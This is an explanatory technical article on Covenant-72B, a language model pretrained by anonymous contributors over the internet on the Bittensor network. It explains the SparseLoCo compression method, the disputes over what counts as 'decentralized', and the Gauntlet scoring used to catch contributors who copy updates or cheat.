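# Covenant-72B: training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet on Bittensor

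## What was announced, and the background it needs

Covenant-72B is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots. The company Covenant AI trained it between September 2025 and early 2026 on computers supplied by outside contributors and linked by ordinary internet connections. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, kept the record of who took part and paid them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues published the technical report, *Covenant-72B*, in March 2026. They report that the model has 72.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). They call the training run the largest of its kind in both model size and computing. They also stress that participation was permissionless, meaning anyone who registered and had the hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 contributors did so.

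The news reached people outside the small field of distributed training. According to 0G's *DiLoCoX*, a company web page from late March, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya mentioned the model to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the All-In Podcast. Huang endorsed decentralized training, and Bittensor's coin, TAO, rose 17% overnight. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described it as a standard model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 and "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026", but he found the way it was made unusual.

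0G Labs (2026), a competitor that builds its own blockchain services for AI, then disputed the record. It said in a press release of 24 March that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters, 48% more than Covenant-72B, eight months earlier, in July 2025.

A parameter count is a weak basis for that comparison because it measures only a model's size, not how much text the model was trained on, how well it works, or who trained it and on what machines. The word "decentralized", which both companies rely on, is an even weaker basis because people use it for several different things.

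### What training does

A language model is a very long calculation. Tokens go in, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a probability comes out for every token that might follow. The parameters are the numbers in the calculation that training can change. For Covenant-72B one can work out where they sit from the dimensions on the model card, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*: 80 layers with about 856 million parameters each, plus two tables of 2.1 billion each that convert tokens into numbers and back. That adds up to exactly the published total of 72,747,327,488. (Lidin and colleagues write that the model uses one shared table for both jobs. That would make it a 70.6-billion-parameter model, so the description is probably a slip.)

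Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model that starts with random parameters learns to predict text. The software feeds it passages and compares its probabilities with the tokens that came next. The measure of error, the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If *p* is close to 1, the loss is close to 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over Covenant-72B's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5, which is roughly where an untrained model starts.

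To bring the loss down, the software computes a gradient. This is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter: how fast the loss would rise if the parameter went up a little. Moving every parameter a small way against its slope makes the loss fall:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Too large a rate overshoots and can wreck the model, while too small a rate wastes computing. Covenant AI raised the rate over the first 1,500 updates to a peak of 0.00012 and planned to lower it gradually to a tenth of that. It used a standard optimizer, AdamW, which also smooths and rescales the gradient before applying it.

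The run's exact token count is unknown. In *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress post, the Templar team explained that contributors sent in only their changes to the model and were free to speed up their own machines. The team therefore estimated the count from the number of active contributors and the work expected of each, with a correction for failed uploads.

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Covenant AI did this with another 14.8 billion tokens, but Lidin and colleagues describe that stage as "offline", separate from the open run. The claim that strangers trained the model together therefore applies only to pre-training.

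### Why the machines normally share a building

One machine would take far too long to process a trillion tokens, so developers train many copies of the model in parallel. Each copy computes a gradient from different text. The copies then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps them identical. Without the averaging, each copy would learn only from its own share of the text, and they would become different models.

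A gradient is as big as the model. For Covenant-72B, at the common precision of 32 bits per number, that is about 2.3 trillion bits. Lidin and colleagues assumed that each contributor could upload at no more than 110 megabits per second, so sending one full gradient would take nearly six hours. Computing it took about 40 seconds, so the GPUs (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic) would be idle more than 99% of the time. A 400-gigabit link, like those 0G mentions for Nvidia's data-center systems, would carry the same gradient in about six seconds, and a large cluster uses many such links at once.

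Training would take even longer over a home connection. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI considered training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes at that speed would limit a model to about 600 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's size.

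This is why large-scale training happens in halls with thousands of GPUs and expensive networking between them, and why few organizations can afford it. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, eases the bottleneck by letting each copy make many updates on its own before the copies synchronize. Covenant AI used a variant, SparseLoCo, that also reduces the data sent at each synchronization. With both methods, the copies drift apart for a while, and whether this makes the finished model worse has to be measured.

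### What "decentralized" can mean

In the weakest sense, "decentralized" training means only that the machines are far apart. A single company can do this with its own data centers. Epoch AI describes Microsoft, Google and others building connected data centers of about a gigawatt each, partly because ten sites of that size are easier to supply with electricity than one site that needs ten gigawatts. Training across one company's sites would be geographically spread out, but that company would still control all of it.

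Another meaning is that the machines belong to different parties. Those parties may know each other well. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* page reports a collaboration in September 2026 in which organizations in three countries, including BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia, trained shared models across four sites. They exchanged only the models' parameters and kept their data on their own sites. Two earlier models trained over the internet, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Psyche Consilience, also ran on whitelisted hardware, meaning that the organizers had approved each contributor. Covenant-72B was open to strangers, who may submit useless work and ask to be paid for it, a problem the other projects largely avoided. Covenant AI addressed it with a scoring system called Gauntlet.

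The most demanding meaning is that nobody is in charge of the run, so no single party can choose whose work counts, change the rules halfway or cut off the pay. A run that anyone can join may still have someone in charge, just as an open marathon has an organizer. Covenant AI chose the training text and prepared it for the contributors. When fewer contributors took part than planned, it held the learning rate flat for 13,500 updates to extend the schedule. These were sensible engineering decisions, but making them required some authority over the run.

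Publicity for the model tends not to distinguish between the three. The TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*, an article from an outlet enthusiastic about Bittensor, praised a run with "no central datacenter, no single owner, and no gatekeeping". The technical report provides decent support for the first and last of those phrases. "No single owner" is vaguer, because it could refer to the GPUs, which did have many owners, or to the project. For 0G's model, even distance is in doubt, because 0G acknowledges that its run was a proof of concept over a simulated slow network.

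### Bittensor in outline

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding entries in batches called blocks. Bittensor's blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds. According to *The network* in Bittensor's official documentation, work such as AI training happens off the chain, while the chain records who participates and how others rate their work, and issues new TAO to pay for it.

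The network is divided into subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. One subnet might provide file storage and another answers to prompts; Subnet 3 was for pre-training. Whoever registers a subnet owns it and writes its rules in software, which the creator keeps off the blockchain, according to Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*. The people who do the work are called miners, a name borrowed from Bitcoin. Researchers in distributed training would call a miner on Subnet 3 a peer. Each peer was a contributor's set of GPUs (at least eight Nvidia B200s or the equivalent) that held and trained a full copy of the model. To join, a contributor opened an online storage folder and posted on the blockchain its location and a key to read it. Nobody had to approve new peers, but the hardware requirement excluded hobbyists.

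Validators score the miners. To become a validator, a participant needs enough stake, meaning coins that it or its backers have committed to it. At the end of each cycle, an algorithm called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores, giving more influence to validators with more stake, and calculates everyone's pay. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that miners receive 41% of the rewards, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%.

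Weighting scores by stake can concentrate authority, because a few holders can own most of the stake. Lui and Sun examined nearly two years of records from all 64 subnets then active and found that in the typical subnet the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. Their finding calls for some caution because they work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor overhauled how it values subnets and seven months before the Covenant run began.

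Under the newer arrangement, each subnet has its own coin, which people buy with TAO. The coin's market price helps determine how much new money the subnet receives. The value of peers' pay on Subnet 3 therefore changed with investors' opinion of the project, and could rise after a well-publicized model or fall sharply after a public quarrel.

### The people and the dates

Covenant AI began as Templar AI, which launched Subnet 3 in late 2024, according to The TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network*. Its first notable model had 1.2 billion parameters and used about 200 GPUs, and later models had up to 8 billion parameters. By mid-2025 the company had added two more subnets and taken its present name. Covenant AI presents the three subnets as parts of one system: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for renting out computing power, and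 Grail for post-training. "Templar" now usually means Subnet 3 and the team behind it.

The founder, Sam Dare, is one of the technical report's nine authors, two of whom are at the Canadian research institute Mila. Jacob Steeves, also known as Const, co-founded Bittensor and co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet with Dare and several others from the Covenant team. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (9 April 2026) reports that Dare announced Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor and accused Steeves of controlling the network and punishing the company. Steeves denied one of the main accusations the next day, saying that a co-founder has no power to suspend a subnet's payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

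The other party to the priority dispute is 0G Labs, led by chief executive Michael Heinrich, which developed its training method with the telecoms company China Mobile. 0G Labs had announced the 107-billion-parameter model at the time, in a press release that survives on The Defiant as *0G Labs Achieves Breakthrough in Decentralized AI Training With 100 Billion+ Parameters*. The 2026 release dates the training to July 2025, which can't be quite right because the paper describing the experiment had appeared in June.

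According to Templar's post, the Covenant run launched on 12 September. The post gives no year, but it must have been 2025, because Epoch AI described the run as under way that December and pre-training was over by early February 2026. The report of completion therefore came about five months after launch.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Templar AI launches Subnet 3 | The TAO Daily |
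| June 2025 | The paper on 0G's training method appears | 0G |
| 22 July 2025 | 0G Labs announces its 107-billion-parameter model | The Defiant |
| 12 September 2025 | The Covenant-72B run starts, with a target of 1.2 trillion tokens | Templar |
| Autumn 2025 | Covenant AI releases the first checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model | Templar |
| By early February 2026 | Pre-training ends | The TAO Daily |
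| March 2026 | Covenant AI publishes the technical report | Lidin and colleagues |
| 24 March 2026 | 0G Labs claims the earlier and larger model | 0G Labs |
| 9 April 2026 | Covenant AI announces that it is leaving Bittensor | The Block |
| 10 April 2026 | Steeves denies having the power to suspend payments | The Block |

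## Cutting the data that training sites must exchange

Storing each value in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve Covenant-72B's gradient to about 145 GB, but after 40 seconds of computing, a peer would still need nearly three hours to upload it at 110 megabits per second. To keep the GPUs busy 95% of the time, the upload would have to take about two seconds, which is roughly 5,000 times faster.

Covenant AI cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 2,200 by combining two savings. Peers exchanged data only once every 30 inner steps, and each exchange contained only a small part of the update, at very low precision. The copies of the model can drift apart between exchanges, and leaving out most of what each peer has computed could also damage the model.

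### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

The idea of rare exchanges comes from federated learning, which trains one model on many people's phones without collecting their data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. At the start of a round every copy has the same parameters, written θ. Each copy then takes H inner steps on its own share of the text, using the AdamW optimizer and without any contact with the others. Copy number r ends the round with parameters θ_r, and the software computes the difference:

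Δ_r = θ − θ_r

This is the pseudo-gradient. Each entry records how far one parameter moved over the whole round. Subtracting Δ_r from θ gives θ_r, so the software can use Δ_r as it would a gradient.

The obvious way to combine the copies is to average their pseudo-gradients and subtract the result from θ, which sets the shared model to the plain average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues tried this and it performed poorly. They did better with a second optimizer that acts once per round and has momentum, a running memory of earlier rounds. If Δ̄ is the average pseudo-gradient, the update is:

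m ← βm + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + βm)

The decay β is 0.9 and the outer learning rate α is 0.7. With these settings, momentum amplifies changes that stay consistent from round to round. If the copies move a parameter by the same amount in the same direction every round, the memory m builds up to ten times that amount, and the shared model moves seven times as far per round as the copies did. If the copies move the parameter up in one round and down in the next, the contributions largely cancel.

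In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged data every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Ordinary parallel training on the same amount of text reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single copy that made eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo saved time and traffic in this experiment, but the model learned somewhat less from each unit of computing.

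The method also tolerated infrequent exchanges and lost messages. Increasing the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly losing half of all messages raised it by 2.1%. Increasing the number of copies from 16 to 64 did not lower perplexity, which was 14.91 with 16 copies and 14.96 with 64, although the 64 copies together trained on four times as much text.

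All of this work used models of at most 400 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Covenant-72B. Later projects trained larger models and sent fewer bits per value. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) tested the method at 1.1 billion parameters and found no noticeable harm from exchanging pseudo-gradients in 16 bits. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues used 8 bits for the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Their software divided the range of values in each block of parameters into 256 buckets and sent the bucket numbers, then added the values at full precision so that rounding errors would not accumulate. With an exchange every 100 steps, this cut traffic 400-fold compared with ordinary training at 32 bits.

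Another approach is to hide the traffic. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes sending the model in pieces while the GPUs carry on computing. In simulations of very large models it kept the GPUs almost fully busy over a 4-gigabit link, where ordinary training needed a terabit. Four gigabits is still 36 times the upload speed that Covenant AI assumed. (DiLoCoX, the method behind 0G's rival model, compresses its exchanges in yet another way.)

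Even an 8-bit pseudo-gradient is too big for Covenant-72B. It comes to 73 GB, which would take 88 minutes to upload after 20 minutes of computing. With 500 inner steps per round, the GPUs would compute for five and a half hours per round but still spend a fifth of their time waiting for uploads, not counting downloads. So the exchanges also had to be smaller.

### SparseLoCo, line by line

SparseLoCo is DiLoCo with a different way of sending and combining the pseudo-gradients. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, developed it at Templar AI and two Montreal universities. After the usual H inner steps, each peer does the following:

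1. Δ_r = θ − θ_r
2. e_r ← βe_r + Δ_r
3. s_r = Q(Top-k(e_r))
4. e_r ← e_r − s_r

The peers then exchange their s_r, and all of them apply the same update to the shared model:

5. θ ← θ − α × (the average of all the s_r)

Line 1 is DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient. Each peer also keeps a private store, e_r, of what it computed in earlier rounds but has not yet sent. In line 2, the peer multiplies this store by β, usually 0.95, and adds the pseudo-gradient. In line 3, it selects the k entries of the store with the largest absolute values, and Q rounds them to a few permitted values. The peer sends only this result. In line 4, it subtracts what it sent from the store and keeps the rest for later rounds. Keeping and updating the store in this way is called error feedback.

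A toy model with four parameters shows the effect. The peer sends one entry per round (k = 1) with β = 0.95, and the example leaves out the rounding.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: pseudo-gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Round 1: sent | 0.9 | | | |
| Left in the store | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The same after decay | 0 | −0.095 | 0.285 | 0.0475 |
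| Round 2: pseudo-gradient | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Round 2: store plus pseudo-gradient | 0.2 | −0.195 | 0.585 | 0.0975 |
| Round 2: sent | | | 0.585 | |
| Left in the store | 0.2 | −0.195 | 0 | 0.0975 |

The peer sent the first entry instead of the third in round 1, but the third stayed in the store and grew to 0.585. If the pseudo-gradient in round 3 is the same as in round 2, the peer sends the first entry again, at 0.39. Without a store, the peer would send the third entry in every round from the second onward, and the second and fourth entries would never reach the shared model.

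The decay halves an unsent value in about 13 rounds, and an entry that receives the same small update every round levels off at 20 times that update. Sarfi and colleagues tried values of β from 0.9 to 0.999 and found 0.95 a safe choice, though in most settings the value made little difference.

Choosing the largest entries matters much more. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a 512-million-parameter model, sending 1.56% of entries per round. The loss was 2.74 when they sent the largest entries and 3.05 when they chose entries at random.

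Line 3 rounds each value to 2 bits, enough for only four levels. Error feedback makes this tolerable because line 4 subtracts the rounded value, so the rounding error also stays in the store and the peer can correct it later. In the tests, 2 bits gave a loss of 2.70, the same as full 32-bit precision. One bit gave 4.79, which is too high for the model to be useful.

SparseLoCo divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and selects the k largest entries from each chunk, rather than the largest across the whole model. A peer must send each value's position along with the value, and a position within a chunk takes only 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096. A position within the whole model would take 37. Chunking also prevents a few parts of the model with unusually large values from taking up the whole selection, and it suits software that already splits a model across several GPUs. It lowered the loss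 only slightly, from 2.73 to 2.72, but made a far bigger difference to related methods that exchange data after every step.

### The size of one file

In the Covenant run each peer sent 64 values out of every 4,096, or 1.56%. Each value took 2 bits and its position 12, so a chunk needed:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Uncompressed, a chunk of 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, 146 times its compressed size. For the whole model, each peer sent about 2 GB per round instead of 291 GB. Since peers sent data only once every 30 steps, the total reduction compared with ordinary 32-bit training was about 4,400-fold, eleven times what INTELLECT-1 achieved.

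Positions take up most of the file, and they could be stored in less space. The 64 positions in a chunk are an unordered set, so storing each as a separate 12-bit number wastes space. Sarfi and colleagues calculated the minimum number of bits per position for several values of k and built a coder that comes within about half a bit of it. They don't list k = 64, but the same formula gives a minimum of about 7.4 bits. With their coder, the file would be around 1.4 GB. The 146-fold figure corresponds to plain 12-bit positions, so it may understate the compression the live system achieved.

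Peers usually send updates for different parameters. If 20 peers' choices never overlapped, they would update 31% of the parameters in a round. Averaging divides an update by 20 even if only one peer sent it, so a single peer has little effect on a parameter unless others send similar updates for it.

### Why Top-k doesn't work with DiLoCo's momentum

Line 5 of SparseLoCo has no momentum, although DiLoCo depends on it. In the 512-million-parameter tests, removing outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Keeping the momentum and sending fewer entries would seem natural.

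That was what the Templar team tried first. Templar's *CCLoco*, a post about SparseLoCo's predecessor, reports poor results from this combination and much better ones with the outer momentum set to zero. Sarfi and colleagues put numbers on it in the July 2026 revision of their paper. They trained models of 178 million parameters with eight copies, 15 inner steps per round and 3.12% of entries sent:

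| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| SparseLoCo | 2.91 |
| DiLoCo, sending everything | 2.97 |
| DiLoCo with momentum on each copy, then Top-k and error feedback | 3.15 |
| DiLoCo with Top-k, error feedback and the usual shared momentum | 3.30 |

The likely reason is that error feedback and momentum both carry values over from earlier rounds, and they work against each other. In the toy model with DiLoCo's momentum added (β = 0.9), the peer sends 0.9 for the first entry in round 1 and nothing for it in round 2. But the momentum still holds 0.81 from round 1, so it moves that parameter by another 0.73 (before multiplying by the learning rate), although the peer's own pseudo-gradient was only 0.2. Over many rounds, the updates from that one entry add up to ten times the original 0.9. This does less harm with a full pseudo-gradient, because each round includes new information about every parameter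 and can counter the momentum. With Top-k, the few entries that were sent keep moving the model while corrections to them wait in the peers' stores. Sarfi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, as a hypothesis.

This explains why the momentum had to be removed, but not why removing it doesn't hurt SparseLoCo the way it hurts DiLoCo. The proposed explanation is that the error-feedback store does the same job as the momentum. Line 2, e_r ← βe_r + Δ_r, has the same form as DiLoCo's m ← βm + Δ̄, except that each peer keeps its own version and deletes the few entries it has just sent.

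To test this, they first gave every DiLoCo copy its own momentum instead of a shared one. Averaging the copies' momentum gives exactly the shared momentum, so this shouldn't affect training, and the loss was 2.759, compared with 2.760 for shared momentum. Then they deleted the largest 25% of entries from each copy's momentum after every round, roughly as SparseLoCo does when it sends them. The loss was 2.761, so momentum apparently still works when its largest entries are regularly deleted.

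I think the resemblance is limited. DiLoCo applies an old update repeatedly, in shrinking amounts, whereas SparseLoCo applies it once and then discards it, so SparseLoCo has no equivalent of the sevenfold amplification. The experiment shows that a momentum memory still works when parts of it are missing, but it doesn't quite show that an error-feedback store is such a memory. Whatever the right explanation, SparseLoCo's measured losses were lower.

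### What the compression costs in quality

The main comparison trained eight copies of a 512-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training, with a full exchange after every step, reached a loss of 2.69. DiLoCo, which exchanged data every 15 steps, reached 2.76 and sent 512 MB per exchange. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 and sent 17 MB. Compared with ordinary training, perplexity was about 7% higher with DiLoCo and 1% higher with SparseLoCo. On these figures, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending a thirtieth as much data per exchange as DiLoCo.

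The Covenant run used harsher settings, however. The 17 MB version sent 3.12% of entries every 15 steps; Covenant's peers sent half that share, half as often. They were also more numerous, up to 20 per round. The closest tests in the revised paper used 16 copies of the same small model, for which ordinary training again gave 2.69:

| Inner steps per round | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo sending 1.56% | SparseLoCo at its best share |
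|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.74 (3.12% sent) |
| 50 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.80 (12.5% sent) |
| 100 | 2.94 | 3.06 | 2.88 (12.5% sent) |

Covenant's 30 steps fall between the first two rows. At 1.56%, SparseLoCo is about level with DiLoCo in one of them and worse in the other, and both methods are well behind ordinary training. The table also shows that the savings from exchanging less often and from sending less each time partly cancel out. Moving from 15 steps to 50 makes exchanges about a third as frequent but quadruples the best share to send, so a developer who wanted the lowest loss would save no traffic. This makes sense because a copy that has trained for longer has changed more of its parameters in ways worth sending.

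These small tests may well exaggerate the harm to a long run. Ten billion tokens, at about 4.2 million per step, is fewer than 2,500 steps, or 49 rounds of 50 steps. A copy that sends one entry in 64 each round can't send the whole model even once in 49 rounds. The Covenant run lasted about 6,190 rounds, enough to send it nearly a hundred times. Sarfi and colleagues also tuned the learning rates for rounds of 15 steps and reused them for rounds of 50 and 100, which may have worsened the results for those longer rounds.

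The largest controlled test supports the same conclusion. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, 50 steps per round and 6.25% of entries sent, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37 and ordinary training 2.34. SparseLoCo's gap to ordinary training was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the 512-million-parameter model at the same settings. The larger model also had its own tuning and a longer run, so its size may not fully explain the smaller gap. On a small mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token, SparseLoCo came within 0.002 of ordinary training.

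It is less clear whether the results at 2 billion parameters hold at 72 billion. Nobody trained a second Covenant-72B in a data center on the same text, and Sarfi and colleagues say that such a comparison is too expensive to be practical. The finished model's test scores rule out a collapse at that scale, but a penalty of a few hundredths in the loss could easily go undetected.

### How much time the exchanges took

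Covenant AI gave the peers a fixed window of 20 minutes for the 30 inner steps of each round. It reports an average of 70 seconds for everything else: compressing the pseudo-gradients, passing the files through cloud storage, averaging them and updating the model. The share of time spent computing, or utilization, is therefore:

20 minutes ÷ (20 minutes + 70 seconds) = 94.5%

Covenant AI calculates 82.1% utilization for INTELLECT-1, based on 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of exchange. Jaghouar and colleagues, the INTELLECT-1 team, report a median exchange of 103 seconds and 95.7% utilization when all the machines were in the United States, 382 seconds and 85.6% with Europe included, and 469 seconds and 83.0% with Asia as well. Distance also made the timing less predictable, and some of the global exchanges took twice the median.

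INTELLECT-1's utilization was slightly higher than Covenant-72B's within one country and clearly lower across the world. It reached these figures while exchanging data less than a third as often. If its global network had paused every 30 steps, as Covenant's did, utilization would have been about 59%.

Covenant AI emphasizes that its exchanges were shorter than INTELLECT-1's even though its model was seven times larger. The improvement is in the file size, which was 2 GB for 72.7 billion parameters, compared with 10 GB for INTELLECT-1's 10 billion. The difference in model size matters less than it seems because, for a given amount of text per step, the computing and the file both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so their ratio stays the same.

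Utilization also doesn't measure how efficiently the GPUs worked while they were computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the planned 8 million tokens per inner step, shared among 20 peers, imply roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU. That is about 12% of the 4.5 × 10¹⁵ that Sarfi and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum of a B200. Their figure looks like Nvidia's rating for a special mode that skips zeros, and against the ordinary rating the share would be about 24%. INTELLECT-1's GPUs reached 36% to 41%. Some of the 20-minute window may have been slack for slower peers. Templar says it shortened the window when it noticed contributors speeding up, which would lower utilization unless the exchanges also got faster.

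### The 70 seconds don't fit the stated speeds

Covenant AI says it measured the 70 seconds with no node exceeding 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. If those limits apply to a peer's whole connection, 70 seconds is too short. Uploading a 2 GB file at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, already twice the reported total. Each peer must then download the other 19 peers' files, about 38 GB, which takes another ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Even if uploading took no time, downloading 38 GB in 70 seconds would require a connection of 4.3 gigabits per second.

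Smaller files would not close the gap. With the compact coding of positions, the upload takes about 100 seconds and the downloads seven minutes.

The same problem shows up in an earlier figure. Sarfi and colleagues give an average of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, again with the test machine staying below 500 megabits per second. Templar AI wrote on the technology forum Hacker News that this run also combined the work of 20 participants. At Covenant's settings, the downloads would take over a minute. Sending half as many entries, with compact coding, would cut that to about 26 seconds, still more than double the reported time. A typing error is a less likely explanation for two odd figures than for one, which suggests that the speed limits mean something other than what they appear to mean.

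My best guess is that the limits apply to each GPU. A peer had at least eight GPUs, and with eight its limits would be 880 megabits per second for uploads and 4 gigabits per second for downloads. Uploading would then take 18 seconds and downloading 76, or about 13 and 53 seconds with compact coding. The times with compact coding add up to 66 seconds, close to the reported 70. This is only a reconstruction, though. The July 2026 revision of the SparseLoCo paper repeats the limits for a single "test node" and doesn't explain how they fit with the reported time.

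The revision makes clear that the 70 seconds came from a test. Templar AI had published the figure in its Hacker News post by 2 September 2025, ten days before the Covenant run began, so it can't be an average over the run's 6,190 rounds. In its progress report from the autumn, Templar gives a communication overhead of 6%, which agrees with 70 seconds per round, but doesn't say whether the team had measured again. The 94.5% is best read as what the system could do under test conditions.

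The difference affects who could take part. If the limits described a peer's whole connection, each round would have needed more than 12 minutes of exchange and utilization would have been about 62%. If the peers had several gigabits per second, 94.5% is believable, but connections that fast are typical of data centers and well-equipped offices. INTELLECT-1's machines had between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. Contributors with eight B200s were probably renting them somewhere with a good connection, so the faster connections seem more likely to me. The training would still have run over the internet, but on faster connections than most people have at home.

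Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with the streaming method on a 1-billion-parameter model, sending a third of the model at a time. The largest single transfer fell from 35 MB to 12 MB, and the loss stayed at 2.51. Streaming spreads the traffic out without reducing the total, which grows with the number of participants. Each peer uploads one file regardless of the number of peers, but downloads a file from each of the others. With 37 peers, the downloads would add up to as much data as one full 8-bit pseudo-gradient, eliminating most of SparseLoCo's download savings. Covenant AI limited each round to 20 contributors.

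## Scoring and paying contributors nobody has vetted

SparseLoCo works only if the peers train their copies of the model. The peers on Subnet 3 were anonymous and earned money for what they uploaded, so some were bound to try to get paid without doing all the training.

Copying was the obvious one. Peers have to download one another's pseudo-gradients, so every storage folder was open to the whole network, and a peer could fetch someone else's file and upload it as its own. One operator could also register several times and upload the same file under each name. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet, describes peers that did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and lived on their reputation. Other peers do harm by accident, for example by training an outdated copy of the model. And a few mean it. One Christmas Day, someone discovered that pseudo-gradients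 with very large values could disrupt the entire subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. (The guide gives no year, but it must have been 2024, soon after the subnet's launch.)

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) present Gauntlet, which scores each peer's result and leaves the method to the peer. They wanted contributors to be free to improve on the standard software by processing more text than it required or tuning its settings. A network could instead try to verify that each peer ran exactly the prescribed computation, by repeating part of it or, as 0G proposes, by using hardware that certifies which program ran, but such a check would have flagged those improvements as violations.

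### Cheap checks on every peer

A validator scores the peers. Each round ends with a short upload window, timed by the blockchain's clock, and the validator ignores files that arrive outside it. It also penalizes peers that send nothing or a file in the wrong format.

Another cheap check is whether a peer still has the same model as everyone else. Each peer uploads two values from every tensor (a block of parameters, such as one matrix), and the validator compares them with its own:

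SyncScore = (1 / αN) × Σ |validator's value − peer's value|

Here N is the number of values and α is the learning rate. In Gauntlet's first version, every round moved each parameter up or down by exactly α, so the score was roughly the number of rounds a peer was out of sync. The limit was 3.

In an earlier version of the system, the developers let peers' models diverge from the validator's. They then struggled to tell whether a poor result came from bad work or from this divergence.

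Each failed check multiplies one factor in the peer's final score by 0.75. Five failures in a row leave 24% of it.

### LossScore: how much one update helps

The main test is to apply one peer's update to the model and see whether the model gets better at predicting text:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − bΔ, D)

θ is the shared model, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, D is a small random sample of training text and L is the loss. If the update brings the loss down from 2.500 to 2.497, the peer's LossScore is 0.003. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

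The step size b is smaller than the learning rate for the real update. A single peer's update is noisier than the average of many, so with a full step even a good one may overshoot and get a negative score. Lidin and colleagues found that large steps also made the ranking of peers inconsistent. For a small step, LossScore is roughly b times the dot product of Δ and the gradient on D, so it measures how well the update follows the direction that reduces the loss on the validator's sample.

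Testing an update takes much less computing than producing it. The validator runs text forward through the model before and after applying the update, and computes no gradients. In the Covenant run it used small batches, while a peer on the standard settings trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long). Even so, the validator tested only some of the peers each round.

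### Checking that a peer trained on its own text

A copied pseudo-gradient gets the same LossScore as the original. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text for the round. Training on a passage usually lowers the loss on that passage more than on other text, so an honest update should help most on the text its sender was supposed to use. The validator computes LossScore on a sample of the assigned text and again on random text, then updates a running average:

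μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text, and γ sets how slowly older results lose weight in the average. A peer that passes the comparison in a share q of its tests ends up with μ near 2q − 1, so passing nine times out of ten gives about 0.8. A peer that copies another's update passes about half the time, because the original peer trained on different text, so its μ stays near zero. If an operator uploads one file under several names, the file can match the text assigned to only one of them, so the others also end up with μ near zero.

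The average takes many tests to settle. With γ = 0.9, for example, a copier's μ would typically be about 0.23 above or below zero, so the copier could look slightly honest for a while.

A peer that alters what it copies is harder to catch. *PoCQ* (2026) describes a defence that records a fingerprint of every update on a shared ledger, for a related kind of decentralized training. The defence caught all four peers that submitted exact copies but none of the four that changed their copies slightly. The altered copies did almost no damage to the model, whose accuracy was 77.20%, compared with 77.59% without any cheating. Gauntlet uses a different test, and a copier would have to mix in some training on its own text to pass it. But the copier would probably still take some of the honest peers' pay while doing little harm to the model.

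### From a rating to a payment

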